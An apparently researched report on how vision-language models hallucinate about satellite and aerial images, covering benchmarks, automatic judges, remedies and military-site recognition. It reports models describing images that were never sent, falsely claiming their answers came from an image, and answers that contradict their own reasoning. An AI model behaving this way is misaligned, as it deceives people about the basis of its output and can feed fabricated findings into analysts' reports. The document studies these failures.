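A model may hold the right information and still write the wrong word. *NoLan* (2026) examined photographs in which LLaVA-1.5 had made errors about objects, and found that the model's image encoder, tested alone, detected with high accuracy whether the objects were present. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025), simple classifiers trained on the numbers inside a model correctly identified objects as present or masked more than 95% of the time. The final layer, which turns those numbers into a score for each possible word, still favoured absent objects that usually accompany the visible ones, such as a laptop or a television. Zhou and colleagues show one similar case in an overhead image, where several middle layers gave a high probability to the correct "No" but the last layer favoured "Yes".

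Small targets in overhead images, however, may give the model little evidence. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates cases in which the model never finds the relevant region from cases in which it finds the region but the target is too small or unclear to identify. In both cases, the model has little visual evidence to outweigh its habit of relying on language patterns.

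Another common explanation is that models give the image less attention when they invent an object. "Attention" here means the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. *HaloProbe* (2026) reports that most of the difference in attention disappears when first mentions of objects are compared separately from later ones. Captions tend to mention real objects several times and invented ones only once, which distorts the overall averages. A tool that flags hallucinations by low attention might therefore mostly be flagging first mentions.

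Training captions are another cause. *Beyond the Visible* (2025) pairs satellite images with captions that a general vision-language model wrote using tags from a map database as extra context. Experts rated a sample of the captions and found no hallucinations in two thirds of them. Most of the rest contained one wrong feature. Even a correct caption can train a model to invent details if it includes information from the map that the image doesn't show. For example, if a long building is labeled a school on the map and in the caption, a model trained on the pair learns to write "school" when given an image of a long roof.

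Many models also tend to answer "yes", because their training questions mostly asked about things that were there. *HalLoc* (2025) found that a high rate of "yes" answers to questions about scenes lowered accuracy where the right answer was "no". Not all models have this bias. *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 15,027 questions about overhead images, including 5,328 where the correct answer was that the object was absent. The published scores imply that Kosmos-2, from 2023, got almost none of these 5,328 right, while the newer Qwen3-VL-8B got about 95% right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got about 98% right but missed roughly a third of the objects that were present, which suggests that less bias towards "yes" can mean more false negatives.

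### How often it happens

Zhou and colleagues built a test of 2,023 questions with reference answers. Three experts wrote 1,080 of them, adding more questions with negative answers and more about things the image does not contain. Experts score each of a model's answers 1 if it is free of hallucination, 0 if it clearly contains one, and 0.5 if they can't tell because the resolution is too low. The model's hallucination-free rate is the average of these scores.

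The experts scored 300 answers from each of seven models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that contained no hallucinations.

| Model | Sensor and resolution | Scene | Object existence | Object attributes | Object relations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 17 | 82 | 87 | 52 | 75 | 69 |
| VHM | 91 | 81 | 75 | 49 | 80 | 68 |
| Qwen2-VL | 61 | 79 | 74 | 57 | 68 | 68 |
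| LHRS-Bot-Nova | 73 | 87 | 79 | 49 | 54 | 67 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38 | 85 | 56 | 49 | 54 | 53 |
| GeoChat | 75 | 55 | 42 | 38 | 48 | 44 |
| LHRS-Bot | 17 | 42 | 43 | 29 | 42 | 36 |

mPLUG-Owl3, a general model, had the highest overall score but was usually wrong about the sensor or resolution. Each model's score in that column is probably based on only about 20 answers, so small differences mean little. The gap between 17% and 91%, however, is too wide to be chance. No model did well on attributes such as colour, shape and number.

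These scores compare short answers with reference answers, so they are close to ordinary accuracy. RSHBench, the test that Liu and colleagues built for *Seeing Clearly without Training*, also examines the reasoning. It has 371 image-question pairs. The prompt requires the model to explain each step from visible evidence, to avoid guessing, and to state when the image does not show enough to answer the question. Three newer models then vote on whether the reasoning or the answer contains anything the image does not support. This definition is closer to "misreport" than to "hallucination" in the narrow sense.

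Below are the percentages of responses with at least one such error, so lower is better. One response can have several kinds of error.

| Model | Any error | Object | Attribute | Position | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 | 30 | 27 | 11 | 21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48 | 26 | 29 | 14 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 33 | 32 | 15 | 30 |
| GLM-4.6V | 50 | 35 | 21 | 9 | 23 |
| GeoZero | 50 | 33 | 34 | 16 | 30 |
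| Llama 3.2 90B | 52 | 36 | 26 | 12 | 29 |
| Claude 3.7 | 56 | 41 | 28 | 11 | 25 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61 | 44 | 32 | 15 | 35 |

About half the responses contained an unsupported statement, although the instructions forbade guessing. One type of logical error, which Liu and colleagues call semantic over-attribution, is giving something a role or function that the image cannot establish. Calling a long building a missile store would be an example. This error appeared in 9% to 18% of responses.

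Surprisingly, LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023, did about as well as GPT-4o, perhaps partly because of the scoring. A response counts once however many errors it contains, so a model that writes little may get a low error rate because it gives the judges fewer statements to fault, even if it interprets images no better.

### What an automatic judge can get wrong

Expert scoring is slow, so both groups use models to check other models' answers. Liu and colleagues compared their three judge models with people on 100 responses. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human verdict 95% of the time, Qwen3-max 75% and Gemini 3 Pro 67%. Because the final label is a majority vote, the two weaker judges can outvote GPT-5.2. The error types are even less certain, because a label counts if any judge in the majority assigned it.

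Zhou and colleagues tried two checkers. The first, Alibaba's hosted Qwen-VL-Max, received the image, the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and an instruction to reason step by step. Its overall hallucination-free rates differed from the experts' by an average of 6%, relative to the experts' rates, compared with 11% when it did not reason first. The difference was larger within categories, at 21% for scenes and 27% for relations, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Even identical rates would not show that the checker and the experts had objected to the same answers.

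The second checker was a small Qwen2-VL that can run on an analyst's own machine. It does not need the reference answer, so it can be used on new images. After training on about 14,000 examples, it was right 87% of the time on similar ones, but it was far too lenient on real output. The checker overrated all seven models, giving GeoChat a hallucination-free rate of 69% compared with the experts' 44%. In one case it accepted a model's statement that a ship was moving fast, "as indicated by the wake it leaves behind", when there was no such ship. A checker that makes the same kinds of visual error as the model it checks will tend to accept that model's errors.

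Both checkers also ranked Qwen2-VL first, while the experts put it third, about a point behind the leader. The difference is small, but both checkers come from the same family of models as Qwen2-VL, so they may be more likely to miss its mistakes.

### Answers that contradict the reasoning

A model's answer may not follow from the reasoning it writes out. *GeoReason* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The model described a parking area as "near saturation" with "numerous objects", then chose the option "sparsely used". That option was correct despite the false reasoning, so a test that marks only answers would have given the model full credit.

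Li and colleagues changed the reward to discourage this. The model writes its reasoning and chooses an option, then chooses again from the same reasoning after the options are shuffled. It earns a bonus if both choices are correct and loses points if they conflict in meaning. This penalises a model for choosing an option by its place in the list. Accuracy on reasoning questions was 24% for the original model, 36% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 44% with the new reward. The gain is only indirect evidence of better reasoning, because the test measures whether answers are correct rather than whether they agree with the reasoning, and its questions come from the same collection as the training examples.

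*Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes FaithRS, a system trained by the team behind RSHBench, and shows that a model can reason correctly and still give the wrong answer. The smallest version of FaithRS reasoned correctly that no red cars were visible on a road, then chose the option for one red car. The largest version correctly located a white building but described the black ground around it as a storage area for coal or ore, which the image could not confirm. An analyst who checked only the building's location would have passed on the unconfirmed report of a stockpile.

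A model can also draw boxes around the objects its answer relies on, so that a reviewer can count them. Guo and colleagues tested whether the boxes support the answer. If a model answers "ten storage tanks" but boxes only nine, the boxes don't support the answer, even though nine good boxes would earn a high score for location. Among GeoChat's correct answers, 51% lacked support from its own boxes, but GeoChat gave its answers and boxes in response to separate requests. Qwen3-VL-8B gave both together, and only 6% of its correct answers lacked support.

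Counting was harder. Qwen3-VL-8B's boxes matched its stated count 72% of the time, and no other model exceeded about 30%. Only 51% of Qwen3-VL-8B's counts were both correct and supported, so in about a fifth of cases its boxes matched a wrong count. The rule is also generous, because an object counts as marked if its centre lies inside any box, so one box around the whole image would support any correct "yes".

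Newer models contradict themselves less on some tasks. *Seeking in Space* (2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus, on spatial questions about scenes they explored, not overhead images. The hosted models almost never gave a comparison that conflicted with two distances they had already given. When asked about the same layout from opposite standpoints, they gave conflicting answers in 10% to 37% of cases. With an ideal route through the scene, the best models' overall contradiction rate fell below 2.5%. A contradiction is a useful warning that at least one answer is wrong, but consistent answers can also be wrong.

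### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Zhou and colleagues warned models that the question might mention objects or attributes not in the image, and had them describe the image in one sentence before answering. Together, the two steps raised LLaVA-1.5's hallucination-free rate from 50.1% to 60.9%. That is a gain of 10.8 percentage points, or 21.63% of the starting value, which the paper's abstract wrongly gives as 21.63 percentage points. The warning alone raised Qwen2-VL from 70.4% to 74.6% and VHM from 60.6% to 65.7%, but it lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on scenes from 57.5% to 51.3%. The description alone made LLaVA-1.5 slightly worse, presumably because a weak model's description contains errors that the answer then repeats.

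Other methods correct the model while it generates an answer. Contrastive decoding, which *MAD* (2026) explains clearly, runs the model on the real image and again on a damaged or blank one. A word that depends on the image should lose most of its score in the second run, while a word that comes from language habit should keep it. The usual formula is:

corrected score = (1 + α) × score with the image − α × score with the damaged image

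Suppose "aircraft" scores 5 both with and without the image, while "trucks" scores 4 with it and 1 without it. With α = 1, "aircraft" stays at 5 and "trucks" rises to 7, so the model writes "trucks". Running the model twice roughly doubles the computation.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the second run by blending the last layer's scores with those of earlier layers that draw more on the image. The gains were small: from 40.5% to 43.1% for GeoChat, from 61.0% to 62.5% for VHM, and from 49.7% to 50.4% for LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.5 also got worse at identifying sensors and resolution, falling from 31% to 20%. The choice of layers matters, since blending in layers 21 to 28 increased hallucinations. The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell hosted models rarely provide.

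Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, did more. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL on 30,000 questions and answers, half of which paired a misleading question with an answer that corrected its false premise. The hallucination-free rate rose from 70.4% to 77.3%. Most of the improvement was in questions about sensors and resolution (62% to 90%) and relations (58% to 72%), while the rate for questions about attributes rose only from 59% to 63%. But Qwen-VL-Max both wrote the training answers and judged the results, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that Qwen-VL-Max rates well. When the researchers checked 100 of the training answers, 14 were wrong.

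FaithRS trains a model to rewrite statements that a small detector flags as unsupported. The detector agrees with labels from larger models 89% of the time. If the model's answer was already correct, it revises only the reasoning. Average accuracy on four tests rose by 11.6 points for the smallest model, 5.9 for the middle one and 3.3 for the largest. However, the largest model's accuracy on one test fell from 62.1% to 57.5%, which Liu and colleagues suggest may be because its answers became more cautious. During training on hard examples, the share of final responses with hallucinations fell from over 85% to under 10%. The same detector was used to reward the model and to measure hallucinations, so the fall is weak evidence of what a human reviewer would find.

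Another approach is to look again at the relevant part of the image. RADAR, the method in *Seeing Clearly without Training*, finds that part by dividing the model's attention map for the user's question by its attention map for a general request to describe the image. This reduces the weight of areas that stand out whatever the question, such as a bright roof. If the resulting map is concentrated in one area, the software enlarges that area and repeats the search inside it. The model then answers from the enlarged crop and the full image with the area outlined. If the map is too diffuse, the model answers from the full image alone, because a crop of the wrong place could add errors.

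RADAR reduced the share of GeoZero's responses with unsupported statements from 50% to 39%. Ratings by GPT-5.2, the judge that agreed best with people, also showed a fall, from 53% to 41%, which makes the result more credible. Gemini 3 Pro's ratings showed a slight rise in factual errors, from 61% to 64%. Accuracy also improved, mostly on fine detail. GeoZero's score rose from 44% to 51% for colour and from 16% to 20% for counting. A simpler cropping method sometimes lowered scores. RADAR requires several passes through the model and access to its attention weights, so users of most hosted models can't apply it in this form.

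Map data can supply information that an image lacks, such as place names. Anderson, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Dataset Generation for Remote Sensing*, gave GPT-4o a satellite image, its location and a matching map, and asked for a caption. They calculated the share of proper names in the caption that did not appear in the map data. Sharper maps lowered this rate, but street labels raised it, perhaps because many run at an angle and are hard to read. Maps without labels led to the fewest invented names but also the vaguest captions. Combining answers to several prompts made no clear difference, possibly because the same invented name appeared in more than one answer.

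This measure covers only names, so a caption could name an air base correctly and invent every aircraft on it without affecting the score. Maps also go out of date, and an analyst usually wants to know what has changed since the map was made.

Parulekar and Ramiya use separate software to measure a drone image and to describe it. The measuring software assigns every pixel to one of five classes: buildings, roads and other hard surfaces, trees, low vegetation or cars. It calculates the area of each class, the main class in each quarter of the image, the number of buildings and cars, and the dominant colours. Mistral 7B, a text-only language model, then turns these results into prose under instructions not to go beyond them. A reader can trace a statement such as "buildings occupy 42.8% of the image" back to the classified pixels.

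As in other chains of models, an error in the first step carries over into the text, here as a precise number. In a false-colour image, the trees are still measured as red. The prompt also allows one sentence of inference from the figures, such as that dense buildings suggest a city centre. Parulekar and Ramiya report an average of 14 numerical details per caption, compared with none for Florence-2, but their scores count numbers and technical terms whether or not they are correct.

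## Answers given without visual evidence

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mirage* that leading models describe images that nobody sent them. They call such a description a mirage. Here the word also covers answers about a blank image or one unrelated to the question, as it does in later research. A hallucination adds something false to a description of a real image, whereas a mirage is not based on any relevant image. A mirage can still be correct, because a guess about a runway, for example, is often right.

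Asadi and colleagues measured how often vision-language models answer questions about images they were never given. They wrote 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories that ranged from chest X-rays to licence plates and satellite views, and sent each one without an image or any mention that one was missing. GPT-5 then checked every reply, and a reply counted as a mirage if it neither noted the missing image nor expressed any doubt. The models tested were among the strongest of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and all of them produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements "on the visual evidence in the data", the rate rose to 90% to 100% for most models.

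The models described missing images in specific detail. When asked which geographic features a satellite view showed, Gemini 3 Pro described Central America, with Lake Nicaragua in dark blue and scattered white cloud. It also read out a Texas licence plate. When asked about the same non-existent tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and descriptions of real images, though they base this on examples rather than a blind test with readers.

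Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat apps than in the programming interfaces that other software uses. The apps lost this advantage when a message with no image attached included the line "Number of attachments: 1". An automated system for processing satellite images would normally use the programming interface, and might well add such a line itself.

### Comparing answers with and without the image

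The basic test is to ask the same question twice. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, write it this way, where M is the model, x the image, q the question and ∅ the absence of an image:

answer with image = M(x, q)
answer without image = M(∅, q)

They label the first answer mirage-like if the replies with and without the image reach the same conclusion in similar words. They label it non-mirage-like if the reply without the image is that the question can't be answered. They call it ambiguous in the remaining cases, where the model invents something without the image but answers differently with it.

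Suppose an analyst asks a model whether an air base has a runway, once with an image and once without, and it answers "yes" both times. The match shows that the question alone was enough to produce the answer. The model may still have used the image when it had one, since the image could have confirmed what it would have guessed anyway. If the answers differ, the model may still have misread the image, because adding any picture can replace one made-up answer with another. A useful third run replaces the image with one of a different air base. If the model reports six fighters on the apron in both images, its report doesn't depend on which base is pictured.

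Comparing single answers is crude, because a model can reach the same answer with very different probabilities. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, compare the probabilities themselves, using a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

D = Σ P(word | image, question) × ln [P(word | image, question) / P(word | blank image, question)]

When "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, D is about 0.37 if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with the image and 0.5 with a blank one. If those probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, D is about 4.5. A value near zero means the image made almost no difference to the answer.

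Researchers also apply the test to whole benchmarks. On six public benchmarks of medical and general questions, Asadi and colleagues divided four models' accuracy without images by their accuracy with them and got 70% to 80% on average. This ratio makes the models look worse than they are because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images would get a ratio of 71% by guessing at random without them. Asadi and colleagues got better evidence by training a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%, so the wording of the questions must reveal a lot about the answers.

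Asadi and colleagues also tried removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On a microscopy benchmark, this lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 61.5% to 15.4%. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%, which suggests that the filter overcorrects. It removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck as well as those whose wording gives away the answer, and it keeps questions that models tend to get wrong without the image.

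Newer models clearly do use images. In *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6-Luna answered 88.4% of 960 items correctly with the images and 54.3% without them.

None of those figures come from overhead images, but the few available for overhead images show a similar pattern. *RSVQA* (2020) paired questions about satellite and aerial images with randomly chosen wrong images, and the models still answered about 73% correctly. Those were small purpose-built systems, much older than today's vision-language models. More recently, Dang and colleagues removed the images from 3,738 questions about overhead images in a popular benchmark. Llama3-8B, a text chatbot, answered 31% correctly, while GPT-4o answered 2% correctly. Guessing would have scored much higher than 2%, so GPT-4o probably declined to answer most of the questions, which would make it the most honest model on this test despite its having the lowest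 score.

### When the model receives a blank image

Hong and Quan looked more closely at what happens inside a model when the image is blank. They took 1,000 questions about everyday photographs, replaced each photograph with a black rectangle, and gave them to nine open models, which made 9,000 pairs of model and question. For each pair they checked three things in order:

1. Does the black image make statements such as "The image is completely black" much more probable?
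2. Does it change the probabilities of the words in the answer, as measured by D?
3. Does the model refuse, or does it answer anyway?

| Category | Statements about a black image become more probable | Answer probabilities change | Reply | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | – | – | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Yes | No | – | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Invented answer | 28.1% |
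| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Refusal | 47.8% |

In 28.1% of cases, the model's calculations reflected the missing image, but the model still answered as if it had a photograph. Two people who did not know how the replies had been categorized read a sample. They agreed on 25 replies of this kind, and found that 20 of them answered directly and gave no sign that the image was black. A reviewer who sees only the text of such a reply would have no reason to doubt it.

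An earlier version of the study reported a visual sycophancy rate of 75.9% and a refusal rate of zero. Hong and Quan have withdrawn those figures because the classification rule had counted 4,299 refusals as invented answers.

Pixtral-12B fell into the sycophancy category in 72% of pairs, while the two Qwen3-VL models refused in 93% and 98%. Within two older families, the sycophancy share rose with model size, from 25.5% to 40.1% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 34.3% to 48.0% in Llama 3.2. Across all categories, the larger Llama model also invented answers to more of the black images than the smaller one (76% against 46%), but the larger Qwen2.5-VL model invented slightly fewer (40% against 46%). The larger Qwen model relied less on language shortcuts, so more of its remaining inventions fell into the sycophancy category.

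The problem has nearly disappeared in Qwen3-VL, which is encouraging, but black images are an easy test. Hong and Quan also gave the models real photographs that contained none of the objects in the question. Qwen3-VL-32B invented answers for only 1.1% of black images, but it described absent objects as present in 14.3% of these unrelated photographs. Pixtral-12B did so in 54.2%. A buyer who tests a product only with a blank image will not detect this kind of error.

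### Questions that presuppose their answer

If a site has no launchers, a model can answer "no" to "Are there any launchers at the site?", but it can answer "Where are the launchers?" correctly only by rejecting the question. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) explains that the first question asks the model to judge whether an object exists, while the second requires it to recognise, unprompted, that the requested information depends on an absent object. Researchers write questions of the second kind from templates. For example, one in *PVFH-Bench* (2026) asks whether an absent object is to the left or right of one that is present. A reply is correct only if it rejects the premise or declines the comparison, so picking a side or giving a bare "yes" or "no" is wrong.

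In *VHM*, Pang, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained a model for overhead images to say when a question can't be answered. Models trained on questions about real objects tend to answer "yes". To counter this, the team wrote more than 45,000 questions, many with false premises. Some are about the colour or position of an object that isn't there, and others are about colours in grey panchromatic images. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly. For absent objects and panchromatic images, the correct answer is that the question can't be answered.

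| Model | Colour, real object | Colour, absent object | Colour, panchromatic image | Position, real object | Position, absent object | Relative position, real objects | Relative position, absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 67 | 23 | 42 | 62 | 12 | 35 | 32 |
| CogVLM | 31 | 68 | 100 | 34 | 17 | 29 | 11 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 48 | 8 | 39 | 54 | 30 | 32 | 29 |
| VHM | 82 | 93 | 93 | 77 | 91 | 48 | 88 |

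The general models, all from 2023, mostly accepted the false premise. CogVLM's perfect score on panchromatic images is less impressive given that it named the colour of real objects only 31% of the time. VHM did well on both kinds of colour question, but the test favoured it. Pang and colleagues drew the test questions from the same set as the training questions, and their example colour questions end by inviting the model to give a reason if the question is unanswerable, which an analyst in a hurry would not do. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, VHM also reported a bridge that did not exist.

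A question may be unanswerable from an image for reasons other than a false premise. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 12,158 unanswerable questions about everyday and computer-generated pictures. Some questions had false premises, some were too vague to answer, and some asked for subjective or philosophical judgments. Others, such as why a group of elephants had gathered at a waterhole, needed outside knowledge. The question about why several vessels left port at the same time is similar.

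On average, the models refused only 21.3% of the questions. The figure is low partly because Zhu and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five strong models had tried to answer it. Most models refused fewer than 5% of the subjective questions, such as whether a scene evokes "the interconnectedness of all living beings", but it is debatable whether giving an opinion on such a question is dishonest. Model size was a poor predictor of refusal. Llama 3.2 90B refused 55.3% of the questions, while the similarly sized QVQ-72B refused 7.4%. Adding random noise to the images generally made models refuse less often, although a poorer image should have made them more cautious.

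Further training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 29% to 99%, but the quality of its stated reasons for refusing fell from 7.0 to 3.1 on a ten-point scale. An analyst needs to know the reason for a refusal. If the image is panchromatic, the analyst needs a different image, but if there is no launcher, that may be the finding itself.

Sometimes the image is perfectly clear and the model lacks the knowledge to interpret it, as when it can make out a vehicle but doesn't know the type. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, studied this with everyday images. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B each question ten times and treated the answer as known if it was right at least seven times. Their measure of honesty rewards knowledge as well as restraint:

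truthful rate = share answered correctly + share unknown and refused

Ordinary fine-tuning raised this rate from 47.6% to 67.1%. However, the share answered correctly fell from 45.8% to 34.4%, so the model was also refusing questions it could have answered. Other training methods preserved more of the correct answers but produced fewer refusals. With worked examples in the prompt, the best method raised the rate from 57.9% to 67.3%, while the share answered correctly fell by less than three percentage points.

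### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training makes mirages likely. Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how improbable the model found the correct answers. A model that ignores every image can do almost as well as one that reads them if the questions give most answers away. The difference in loss between the best model of each kind is:

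loss ignoring images − loss using images = I(answer; image | question)

An image can lower a model's training loss only by the information it adds about the answer once the question is known. If 95% of training questions about runways have the answer "yes", the image can lower the loss on those questions by at most 0.20 nats, compared with 0.69 if the answers are evenly split between "yes" and "no". Training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so models don't learn how to respond to these cases.

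The remedy is to include blank and mismatched images in training. Ahmed and colleagues first took the network that converts image data for the language model and trained it to match questions with the right images. They then paired each question with four images: the correct one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind, and a wrong one of a different kind. They trained the model to decline to answer when given any of the last three. They applied this method to ten open models, some more than once with different random starting points, for 15 training runs in all. The images were medical scans, documents, scene text and video frames.

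The models produced mirages on 45.0% to 88.2% of the invalid inputs before training and on 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. The true rates are probably lower in both cases, because the automatic judge labeled more replies as mirages than people did. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs.

| Input | Unwanted response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
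| Wrong image of a different kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The method almost eliminates mirages on black images, but the model still answers about a quarter of the time when given a wrong image of the same kind. The model refused between 3.5% and 25% of valid images across the four runs, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most refusals. In one run, another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44% of valid images, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. Blurring valid images also made a trained model decline more often, which could be sensible or a nuisance when a satellite image is hazy.

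Users of hosted models usually can't retrain them, but they can check the input first. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, use a separate image encoder to compare each part of the picture with the question. If the picture is relevant, some parts should match the question increasingly well in the encoder's later layers. They tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on medical images, documents, scene text and video. Without the check, the models produced mirages on 57.3% to 75.0% of all inputs. Three quarters of the inputs were invalid by design, so the models answered at least 76% of the invalid ones. The check reduced mirages to 7.5% of all inputs and added less than a fifth of a second per question.

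Ahmed and colleagues found that a similar check on Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched the trained model's mirage rate. The trained model was correct more often on valid images (45% compared with 38%) because a check can only block answers, not improve them.

### Dishonesty or a product of training

Pang and colleagues call it "lying" when a model names the colour of an absent object. Some evidence supports this strong word. Hong and Quan trained simple classifiers on the numbers inside each of their nine models, and these distinguished a black image from a real one at least 99% of the time. The models therefore had information that the image was missing, but their answers concealed it. Many mirages also open with a phrase such as "Based on the image provided", which is a false statement about where the answer came from. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to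 guess, it scored lower on most types of question than when they said nothing. They infer that a model in mirage mode works differently from one that is openly guessing. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that models learn to answer this way because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers however the model reaches them.

The other reading is that mirages result from a gap in training and involve no aim to mislead. Hong and Quan say that their term "visual sycophancy" does not imply that a model seeks approval, and their test put no pressure on the models to please anyone. The classifiers show that the information was present, but they do not show that it affected the answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues likewise warn that their own evidence from inside models shows only correlations.

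The experiments by Ahmed and colleagues support this second reading. Further training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on valid images alone raised its mirage rate from 45% to 96%. Adding black images to the training removed mirages on black images but left the rate at 92% for wrong images. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the overall rate at 77%. If the model had a general tendency to deceive or to be honest, its behaviour would be unlikely to change for one kind of input at a time. It seems instead to have learned separate behaviours from the particular examples in its training.

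The two readings overlap, since a habit of bluffing that reinforcement learning rewarded would also be a product of training. To separate them, researchers would have to alter the internal signal for a missing image and see whether the answer changed. In this report, honesty is a property of the output, so a mirage is dishonest on either reading. On the second reading, however, a model that reliably declines one kind of bad input may still invent answers for another kind that its developers did not think of.

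### A hypothetical site report

Imagine that a monitoring team sends 10,000 satellite tiles a day to a vision-language model. One night the transfer of a tile showing an airfield fails, and the software substitutes a black image of the same size. Along with the black image, the model receives a statement that one image is attached and the question, "Where are the launchers, and what are they doing?" Its output describes two launchers on the northern apron beside a long building and a support vehicle to the east. A text chatbot then merges this output with the previous day's report, producing a new report that two launchers "remain" at the site. No one has seen the actual tile, and the airfield may have been empty.

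Suppose the transfer works, but an error in the coordinates selects a tile from another airfield 20 kilometres away. The image is sharp and shows an apron, a long building and some trucks. The model might call the trucks launchers because that word was in the question. Even if it describes the tile perfectly, the report will be false about the site. Even an ideally honest model could not detect the mistake without some way of knowing what the right airfield looks like.

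The rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B give only a rough idea of the scale, because they come from medical, document, text and video images and could be quite different for satellite tiles. If ten of 10,000 tiles a day failed to transfer and left black images, the untrained model would write about seven false reports a day and the trained one almost none. But the trained model would also refuse about 1,480 of the 9,990 valid tiles, compared with 260 before training. If the ten bad inputs were instead tiles of the same kind from the wrong site, the trained model would still write two or three false reports. Ordinary software is the better first defence against these particular failures, because it can check before the model receives the question that the file arrived complete, that its pixels are not all the same colour and that its coordinates match the site.

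## Recognising military sites, decoys and faked images

A model may receive the right image, describe what it shows, and still fail to recognise a military site. Such sites are rare, so most places that look like one are something else. Models also have few public examples to learn from. Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *RRS-10K* that companies own most of the relevant images and that one of the few open collections has only 300 annotated pictures. Finally, a roof often hides what a building is for, as with the supposed missile store at the airfield.

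### A model trained to find missile sites

The 300 pictures come from *MilChat* (Köksal and Alatan, 2025). The two engineers, at a university in Ankara, trained a small vision-language model to recognise surface-to-air missile sites. They renamed the model SAMChat in the journal version (2026), but the figures here are from the first version.

Köksal and Alatan started with a public list of missile-site coordinates compiled by satellite-image enthusiasts. They downloaded a picture of each location, and an expert in military imagery checked whether it showed a military area. This produced 318 pictures of 129 sites. For civilian examples, they used pictures of random points around city centres worldwide, shifted slightly so that some would show suburbs, farmland or empty ground.

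Qwen2-VL-72B, a much larger open model, wrote a caption of four to six sentences for each picture. A missile site counted as easy if its caption contained a word such as "military", "missile" or "silo", and as hard if it didn't. The training set had 101 easy sites and 200 civilian pictures. The test set had 15 easy sites, 188 hard ones and 100 civilian pictures. The two sets include 304 of the 318 military pictures, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the other 14.

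Köksal and Alatan built SAMChat from Qwen2-VL-2B, a model small enough to run on a portable device. They first trained it on long descriptions that GPT-4o had rewritten as step-by-step reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers about missile sites for including military words and answers about civilian images for omitting them. They also rewarded the model for setting out its reasoning in the right format, regardless of its content. A correct answer from SAMChat can therefore come with an explanation that the image does not support.

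The test looked for the same military words in each model's final answer.

| Model | Missile sites recognised | Civilian pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SAMChat | 80.8% | 2% |
| SAMChat, trained on short captions only | 47.8% | 1% |
| LHRS-Bot | 40.4% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.0% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 27.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, before training | 19.2% | 1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.3% | 1% |
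| OpenAI o1 | 13.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 7.4% | 1% |
| GeoChat | 0% | 0% |

The rise from 19% to 81% is good evidence that a few hundred well-chosen pictures can teach a small model a narrow skill. The comparison with the other models, all from 2025 or earlier, is less fair. The hard sites are by definition those that Qwen2-VL-72B failed to identify as military, so it could recognise only the 15 easy ones, or 7.4% of the total. Pictures that one model gets wrong are probably harder than average for other models too.

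The wording of the question also mattered. Qwen2-VL-72B mentioned something military for 101 of the 318 pictures when asked to explain the image, but recognised 245 when asked a yes-or-no question about whether the area was military. Köksal and Alatan say the direct question gives the model a strong hint. They don't report how many civilian pictures the model would have called military, so part of the improvement could come from a tendency to say "yes".

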